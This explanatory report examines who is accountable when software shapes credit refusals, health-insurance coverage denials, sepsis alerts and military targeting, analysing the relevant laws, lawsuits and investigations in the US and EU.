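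The bureau announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the statute requires, and would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators, state attorneys general and applicants can still act. An applicant who receives no reasons can easily show that the lender broke the law, but one who receives a plausible but false reason has little cause to suspect it, and would need the model to prove it false. An examiner who can demand the lender's records is much better placed to catch this, so reduced supervision probably harms such applicants more than the loss of the circulars does.

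### Discrimination that nobody intended

A refusal notice can be accurate and still conceal discrimination. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women. The model has no information about sex, but it lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women. The bank tells a woman it rejects that the reason was her employment history. That reason is true and specific, but she cannot learn from it that the bank rejects women more often than men.

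She would also struggle to prove that anyone at the bank meant to exclude women. The developers set the software to minimise defaults, and it found the pattern in past records. The model's weights show how it treats an employment gap, but not why somebody included employment gaps in the data. To prove intent, she would need evidence about people, such as an internal message, and there may be none because nobody intended to exclude women.

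American discrimination law addresses this problem through disparate impact, or the "effects test". For almost 50 years, Regulation B indicated that the test could apply to credit. A court checks whether a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. If it does, the practice may be unlawful unless it serves a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. Here, the bank would argue that employment gaps predict default. The applicant might reply with another version of the model that approves 58 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women, with a default rate of 3.1 per cent instead of 3.0. The court would then have to decide whether the second model meets the bank's need well enough.

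An effects claim concerns results that outsiders can measure even if nobody understands how the model works. It suits learned models particularly well, because developers usually train many versions and can check whether one that is almost as accurate has a smaller gap between groups. It still requires data on many applicants, which a woman who has been refused credit does not have. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, so researchers often have to estimate them from names and addresses.

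In April 2026 the bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral factor as a substitute for a protected characteristic. The bank's developers could not lawfully use employment gaps in order to keep women out, but a claim now depends on showing that they did so for that reason.

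This could matter to a lender with an opaque model even if nobody at the company wants to discriminate. If liability depends only on motive, replacing a loan officer with software removes one place a plaintiff could find it. Participants in the AeonTech study may have reasoned this way when they rated the company's liability.

### The bureau's legal reasoning

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its final rule mainly on the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended effects. It reasoned that discrimination laws do so when their text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the state of mind behind it, provided that this fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and employment law similarly covers acts that "otherwise adversely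 affect" a worker. ECOA only prohibits lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which the bureau reads as a reference to intent.

When the Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, it relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau accepts that these reports support the effects test but gives more weight to the words Congress enacted. It also thinks the test could defeat the purpose of the Act, because a lender worried about unequal results might take race or sex into account when designing its policies, or avoid a new policy that would widen access to credit.

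Opponents point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also has no wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers them. The bureau replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would serve no purpose if the section covered only intentional discrimination. It finds nothing comparable in ECOA. Opponents also note that a court setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far the violation was intentional, which seems to imply that some violations are not. The bureau thinks the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as acting purposely rather than knowingly.

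The bureau's textual argument is respectable, but its treatment of the home-loan section is less convincing. The bureau itself says the Court did not meaningfully analyse that section and simply cited an earlier case with similar language. This leaves room for the bureau's reading, but it also makes it harder to claim that wording about effects is essential. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. Two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers effects, though without analysing its text, and two more have assumed it. Since 2024 courts have also had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so the bureau cannot settle the question.

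Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, a Californian non-profit, filed the first in Washington in May 2026. The ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026) reports that BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders comply with fair-lending law, joined them. Both companies presumably stand to lose business if lenders stop testing for unequal effects. According to the National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that the bureau allowed too little time for comment and did not properly assess the rule's impact.

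On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit, in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes a director at NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, as saying that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". This is a lawyer's claim on behalf of her clients, and no court has tested it in this case.

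An applicant's legal position depends on the type of loan and where she lives. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still make them liable for unintended effects. An applicant refused a mortgage can therefore still bring an effects claim, but one refused a car loan or credit card may need a state law that allows it. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including in lending. National lenders may go on testing their models because of these laws, as some commenters on the rule predicted.

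### The Apple Card inquiry

An effects test can also clear a lender. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Hansson said that customer-service staff blamed the algorithm but could not explain the difference. The story spread as an example of a sexist algorithm, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

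In March 2021 the department reported that it had found no violation of fair-lending law. It had analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York for both intentional discrimination and unequal effects. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. A lender assesses each person's own credit record, so spouses who share their money may receive different limits, though many of those who complained had assumed they would receive the same one. A wife who mostly uses a card on her husband's account may have much less credit history than he does.

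The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. A clear explanation in the first week might have prevented much of the suspicion, but the law on adverse action notices did not guarantee one. Under Regulation B, a person who accepts a card with a low limit has generally not suffered an "adverse action", so the bank does not have to give her its reasons.

Secrecy harmed the bank in this case, because people who could not see how it set their limits assumed it was discriminating. They were right to ask, since nobody outside the bank could have told whether its model discriminated unlawfully. The department found that the bank treated applicants with similar credit records alike, but this does not establish that the card was fair to women, because marriage and past lending may have given them weaker records to begin with. The department also did not publish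 the applicants' data, so outsiders have to trust its analysis.

### The European right against automated decisions

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her side of the case and contest the decision. She can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

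The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. Many European lenders buy a score from a credit agency and then decide for themselves. If an applicant asks the lender to explain the score, the lender may not know how the agency calculated it. If she asks the agency, it can say that it only produced a number and did not refuse anyone. This resembles the problem of many hands that Nissenbaum describes.

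SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as a trade secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise be unprotected, because the lender would owe them information held by the credit agency, which would have no duty to disclose it.

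The ruling does not fully settle when a lender draws strongly on a score. A bank has a good case that its staff make the decisions if they regularly approve people with poor scores, but a much weaker one if they could do so and almost never do.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

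This would mean telling the applicant with 90 points that she would have passed with 95 points for card utilisation instead of 40. That is more useful than an American notice that lists only "card utilisation". A bank can produce the same kind of statement from a model with 400 trees by changing her data and running the model again, though such tests have limits.

The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The federal judge in Idaho sought a similar compromise over the assessment manual.

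The American duty still has some advantages. It covers refusals by people as well as machines, and the lender must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A European who wants the logic behind her score usually has to know that she can ask, and work out whether to ask the lender or the agency.

### The AI Act and changes to Article 22

The European Union's AI Act adds a right to explanation that can apply even if a loan officer considers an automated score and then makes the decision herself. The Act classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 lets people ask the institution that used such a system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental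 rights. The right applies only where other European law does not already provide one.

The Act's duties for high-risk credit systems, which include record-keeping, human oversight and checks on data quality, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not formally postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that nobody can rely on it until the rules defining those systems apply. The Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it may not cover a points table that a lender's staff drew up by hand, just as Canada's register might have left out Robodebt's averaging.

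Ordinary borrowers may get more protection from the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and have a person review the decision. This applies even if the decision is only partly automated or the system is not high-risk.

The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22. Its draft of November 2025 replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of when companies may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but a lender could rely on the one for contracts even if its staff could make the decision themselves. An applicant could therefore no longer argue, as she can now, that automation was not "necessary" because a loan officer could have read her file. She would keep the right to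 demand human intervention and contest the result. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to any change, and Article 22 applies as it stands until they do.

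## How did coverage algorithms come to compete with doctors' judgement?

A health insurer that refuses to pay for treatment often contradicts a doctor who has examined the patient. American insurers did this long before they had predictive software, through a process they call utilisation management. Their staff compare a doctor's request with the insurer's criteria, either before treatment (prior authorisation) or during it, and refuse to pay for care they consider unnecessary.

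The practice is especially common in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older and disabled people. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more when members use less care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress intended this, because it expected private plans to control costs better than the government could.

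Post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that follow a hospital stay, is an obvious place for insurers to save money because facilities charge by the day and reasonable doctors can disagree about when a patient is ready to go home. An insurer that could predict the discharge date would know which stays to question.

### nH Predict

naviHealth supplies such predictions with a tool named nH Predict. The company began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. Patients and their families are suing both companies in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. UnitedHealth says in its memorandum that the results include the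 patient's estimated length of stay in a skilled nursing facility, expected improvement there, need for help afterwards and risk of returning to hospital.

Suppose the tool predicts that a woman with a broken hip will stay 17 days. Her daughter can then arrange home care and a handrail. But some similar patients stayed longer, perhaps because of an infected wound that was not in the tool's data. The estimate also reflects how long insurers were willing to pay for earlier patients' care, which may differ from how long those patients needed it.

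Medicare instead covers a stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in a skilled nursing facility. By day 17, a nurse can examine the woman to find out whether she needs that care, so the length of other people's stays is no longer very informative.

UnitedHealth denies using the prediction to decide coverage. A spokesman said the tool was a guide for providers and families (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, 2023). According to the company's memorandum, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient and can approve more days. If she is unsure whether the care is necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth maintains that they do so without relying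 on nH Predict.

### How a prediction could become a decision

Even by UnitedHealth's account, coordinators use the prediction to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the company says they make the final choice of date. At each review, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. The prediction therefore helps determine when a doctor who can stop payment looks at the case.

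The number of referrals matters because each one is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose medical directors wrongly end coverage in 5 per cent of referrals where the patient still needs care. If such a patient is referred four times, and the mistakes are independent, her chance of wrongly losing coverage at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

Staff targets could give the prediction much more influence. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth wanted stays to end within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter by the former Cigna executive and industry critic Wendell Potter, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

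One per cent of 17 days is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator with 100 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, could exceed the predicted total of 1,700 days by 17 days. A single patient who needed 34 days would use up all 17. If a second patient needed longer than predicted, the coordinator would have to find someone who could leave early, or refer more borderline cases to a medical director.

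The coordinator in this example never refuses anyone, and the medical director may read every file carefully. But the target affects which files he receives, and the colleague who sends them has a reason to want shorter stays. UnitedHealth could therefore be right that only doctors deny care, even if the prediction affects who loses it. Whether it does depends on how strictly managers applied the target, which no court has yet decided.

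A Senate investigation gives the plaintiffs some support. In October 2024 the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report based on documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealth refused 10.9 per cent of requests for prior authorisation of post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019.

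The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not prove it. naviHealth was already managing this care throughout 2020, so the tool's introduction cannot by itself explain the rise over the next two years. Insurers also relaxed prior authorisation for part of 2020 because of the pandemic, which may have made that year's rate unusually low. The figures cover requests to enter a facility, while many of the plaintiffs lost coverage during a stay. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023.

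### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then told him that more days were "not medically necessary". The plaintiffs say that he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy and that his therapist's notes still described weakness and paralysis. He appealed and lost. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later.

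UnitedHealth gave Lokken a reason, but he could not tell from it whether nH Predict had played any part. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused requests for the tool's reports, saying the reports were proprietary. They also allege that another patient, Glennette Kell, asked after each denial which doctor had made the decision and never got a name. UnitedHealth describes the tool as a source of information for members and their families. The companies' records should show how often families received the reports.

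His estate sued in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed because UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The court is therefore deciding whether the tool or doctors made the coverage decisions, not whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether nH Predict is accurate. UnitedHealth could have broken its promise even if every prediction was correct, as long as the tool made the decisions, but if doctors truly made them, the plaintiffs could lose despite poor predictions.

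The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and expected benefits, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the work and membership of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to whether the company had broken its promise.

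The plaintiffs can thus investigate how UnitedHealth used nH Predict, but they cannot inspect the model itself. Evidence of its use is probably more helpful to their contract claim than access to the model would be. They will have more trouble finding out whether the predictions were accurate, although UnitedHealth must produce documents that analyse the model, including any accuracy tests the company carried out.

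The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because a policy under which software decides coverage is worth less than the one UnitedHealth sold them. They make this argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), which opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts generally will not reconsider a price that a regulator has approved. On 1 September 2026, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

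She also asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to represent all affected members, and had ruled out a trial before about December 2027. Three years after the first complaint, no court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care.

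### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system is much simpler and makes no prediction about the patient. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it in a ProPublica investigation in March 2023. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. When a doctor's bill arrives, software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they do not match, the software puts the claim into a batch for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signs off the batch.

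The reporters obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would have taken 25,000 hours. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the refusals without opening any files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx is a sorting tool that doesn't use artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also says that nobody loses care, because the review takes place after treatment. That last point is fair and distinguishes these patients from people like Lokken, but they may still have to pay the bill if Cigna refuses their claims.

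The average of 1.2 seconds is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a doctor need not study the file when a claim is wrong on its face, and one decision can reasonably cover a thousand identical claims. Signing claims in batches becomes a problem when the reason for a test is in the patient's notes but not in the diagnosis code on the bill, because a doctor who has not read the notes can only confirm that the codes do not match.

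PxDx is hardly opaque in a technical sense, since anyone with the list could follow it. But patients could not see the role of the doctor who signed. They read in their letters that a medical director had reviewed the claim, and had no reason to suspect that the review took a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October Cigna members suing over these automated denials asked a federal court in California to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

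### What appeals can show about errors

The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the Lokken plaintiffs, who inferred it from appeals. They allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders ever appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 denials would never be reviewed on appeal.

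| | Plaintiffs' rates | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 20 | 1,200 |
| Overturned on appeal | 18 | 960 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The last two rows assume that every appeal was decided correctly. The lowest rate also assumes that all the unchallenged denials were correct, and the highest assumes that they were all wrong. The plaintiffs' figures are therefore consistent with almost any true rate.

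The error rate would be 90 per cent only if the appealed denials were typical of the rest. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the rate lower among denials that weren't appealed. But very ill patients may have strong cases and be unable to pursue them. Idaho's reviews of care budgets had the same problem.

The plaintiffs' two percentages are also doubtful. The 0.2 per cent comes from a study by the health-research organisation KFF of plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which are a different product from Medicare Advantage. The 90 per cent is an allegation made "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but have not yet proved it. It covers appeals to the insurer and to federal administrative judges, but omits appeals to the independent organisations between those stages, where several of the named plaintiffs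 lost. It also does not separate denials that nH Predict influenced from other denials.

KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, which the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered repeats, are more reliable. In 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of those they reconsidered. That is roughly 300,000 reversals, or at least 9.6 per cent of all refusals. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that patients refused nursing-facility stays won about 95 per cent of appeals, or 97 per cent when naviHealth had processed the request.

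These numbers show that insurers often refuse care that they later agree to cover, but not how often software was responsible. A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless, because a doctor may send records on appeal that the insurer had not seen. Still, an insurer that reverses four out of five appealed refusals has good reason to examine the refusals that nobody appealed.

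The insurer may not realise how many of its denials were wrong. If a patient accepts a mistaken denial and goes home, the insurer's records show a stay that ended without complaint, just as they would after a correct denial. Counting overturned denials can also mislead, because it treats a denial upheld on appeal as correct. The plaintiffs describe how Carol Clemens, who could barely speak or walk, appealed the end of her coverage and lost. They say she fell at home three days after leaving the facility and soon needed hospital treatment for a brain bleed.

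Insurers more easily notice stays that are too long, because each unnecessary day in a nursing facility costs them money. A manager who relied on these records would see the savings from shorter stays but few of the cases where care ended too soon, and might conclude that the predicted stays were too long. If the shortened stays were then added to the database, the tool would predict shorter stays for later patients. An insurer can therefore have an accountability sink even when its appeals system works, because most complaints never enter that system.

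A random sample would remove much of this uncertainty. Independent doctors could review 400 randomly chosen denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. If they found 60 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 15 per cent, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The insurer already has the files, so neither trade secrets nor a complex model would prevent the review. According to the Senate subcommittee's staff, UnitedHealth explored a different kind of analysis in December 2022, when a working group met to discuss how machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

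### Medicare's own pilot

The government is now testing similar methods in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorisation. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should last six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and electrical nerve stimulators. The government requires licensed clinicians to make every recommendation not to pay.

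On 25 March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, sued the agency for records about the pilot. The EFF had requested them in January under freedom-of-information law and says it received no answer. It wants to know how the systems work, how well they perform and what safeguards the agency has against wrongful denials. The suit does not try to stop WISeR, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses.

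The EFF alleges that WISeR has approved a much smaller share of requests in Texas than the roughly 92 per cent that Medicare Advantage plans approve. The comparison may be unfair because the pilot covers only services that the agency already suspects are overused. The EFF has a stronger objection to how the technology companies are paid, which it says can include up to 20 per cent of the savings associated with denied care. If so, a company could earn as much as $2,000 for refusing a $10,000 treatment.

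The rule about clinicians does little to remove that incentive, because a company that earns more from refusals may also employ the clinicians who recommend them. The incentive resembles naviHealth's reported target, except that the reward would go to the company instead of the coordinator. The records could show how often clinicians disagree with the software and how long they spend on each case. Without those figures, the public knows only that a clinician takes part in each refusal.

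### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Regulators have mostly responded to coverage algorithms by requiring that a qualified person make the decision. A federal rule for Medicare Advantage, in force since 2024, requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024, the Medicare agency issued guidance with an example that closely resembles nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it must reassess the patient before ending coverage and may not rely on the prediction alone.

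Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also prohibits software from basing its assessment solely on data about groups of patients. The Act would probably not have helped a Californian in Lokken's position, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims for a similar reason.

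These laws differ in how much they require of the clinician. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from refusing care based solely on an algorithm's result. An insurer could comply by adding a doctor who agrees with the software nearly every time, much as a European lender might claim that its staff, not a credit score, made the decision. Arizona requires medical directors to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement, so an insurer there would struggle to justify signing refusals in batches. None of these provisions clearly prohibits insurers from setting targets for coordinators, who do not refuse care themselves.

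A clinician's involvement also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since insurers' doctors refused necessary care before they had software. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a Stanford University study of AI in insurance review, made this point to Norman and Tahir of KFF Health News, warning that AI could reproduce or worsen "a bad human system" because it would learn from that system's decisions.

Mello added that her team had found "real positives alongside the risks". Faster approval is the most plausible benefit. If software approved straightforward requests immediately, patients would wait less and insurers' doctors would have more time for difficult ones. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money but does not deprive the patient of care. A law that restricts automated refusals but permits automated approvals keeps most of this benefit. But insurers may prefer to save money in other ways.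 Norman and Tahir report that executives from nearly every major health insurer told investors this year that using AI in coverage decisions would cut costs.

### Sepsis alerts at the bedside

Hospitals have had a related problem with software that advises doctors about treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, developed a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it even though Epic had published little about how it worked and nobody outside the company had tested it thoroughly.

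In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At the alert level they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays, which included only 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33 per cent. Doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Between a patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63 per cent of the time, compared with at least 76 per cent in Epic's own figures.

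Michigan researchers found in 2024 that the model's apparent accuracy seemed to come largely from doctors' existing suspicions, which were reflected in their orders. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. When they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected infection, the figure was 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

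The Michigan team evaluated the model without its formula, using only its scores and the later outcomes, as ProPublica's reporters had done with COMPAS. Outsiders would need UnitedHealth's records to evaluate nH Predict the same way, and even those records would not show how a patient would have fared if the insurer had kept paying.

Epic revised its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Since January 2025, federal rules have required companies with certified record systems to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they developed and tested them. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. A hospital can still compare a tool's alerts with what happened to its own patients if it has the staff.

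## Who decides when software proposes military targets?

UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse care, and the Pentagon says that only people decide what to attack. In both cases, software can influence which files reach the person who decides, and when. The Pentagon's claim is much harder to check. Lokken received a letter and could appeal, but people whose home or school is bombed may never learn why the army chose the building, let alone whether software proposed it.

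### From sensor data to strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The US military runs much of it through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies built under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. The article adds that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

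The table follows a building through the chain in simplified form.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combine images, video, radar and signals | Choose where to point the sensors |
| Identify | Label objects and match the site to a database record | Confirm what the site is |
| Nominate | Recommend sites and rank them | Add, remove or reorder targets |
| Plan | Suggest a weapon and draft a legal justification | Estimate civilian harm and give legal advice |
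| Approve | Display the file | Approve or reject the strike |
| Strike and assess | Compare images from before and after | Launch the weapon and judge the result |

Software has its greatest influence when it nominates and ranks targets, before a commander formally approves the strike. Suppose it sorts 5,000 sites and recommends 1,000 for the first day. The commander can reject any of the 1,000 but will probably never look at the other 4,000. An article on the defence site War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap". Civilians face a further danger because each file already describes the site as military, so the reviewer has to find a reason to doubt that description. Dutch benefits staff were in the same position with the applications their model had flagged.

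The 2026 war with Iran was widely reported to have begun with 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. War on the Rocks calculates that this pace leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, but that is the average interval between strikes, not necessarily the time anyone spent on a target. With 50 teams working in parallel, each could spend 72 minutes on a target, and planners could have prepared many of the files before the war. Judging how carefully people reviewed the targets would require records of how long each reviewer had a file open.

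### Why rules for autonomous weapons can miss decision support

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Some ships' missile-defence guns can work this way, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to respond. Maven, by contrast, is a decision-support system. It proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack them with a separate weapon.

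The main American rule on autonomy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

A missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved easily meets the directive's standard. It would still do so if software had found the site, ranked it and drafted the legal justification, and the officer had approved it after a glance, because the missile's design leaves the choice of target to a person. The standard does not cover how that person makes the choice. The law of war still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whoever or whatever proposed it, but that duty sets no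 particular limits on the software.

The directive does not define "appropriate". It sets no minimum time for a decision, does not list what operators must know about a target, and does not require them to understand how the software reached its result. The standard also covers only what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon could meet it even if its operators never rejected a target. A separate provision requires people who use these weapons to take "appropriate care", which is just as vague.

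In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US delegation defended the flexibility by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners may have weeks to consider whether to strike a building. But the department could still set different minimums for different kinds of attack, which the directive does not do.

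Campaigners prefer a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". They haven't agreed on a definition either, but they usually mean that a person must understand the weapon well enough to predict its effects, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have time to intervene. An officer who approves a recommendation without knowing where it came from would have trouble meeting the second condition.

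A 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the definitions may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the new policy covers only weapons that attack without human approval, it still won't cover Maven, no matter how much of the targeting work Maven does.

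### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and, in a report republished by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts present systems, in which a person initiates an action, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

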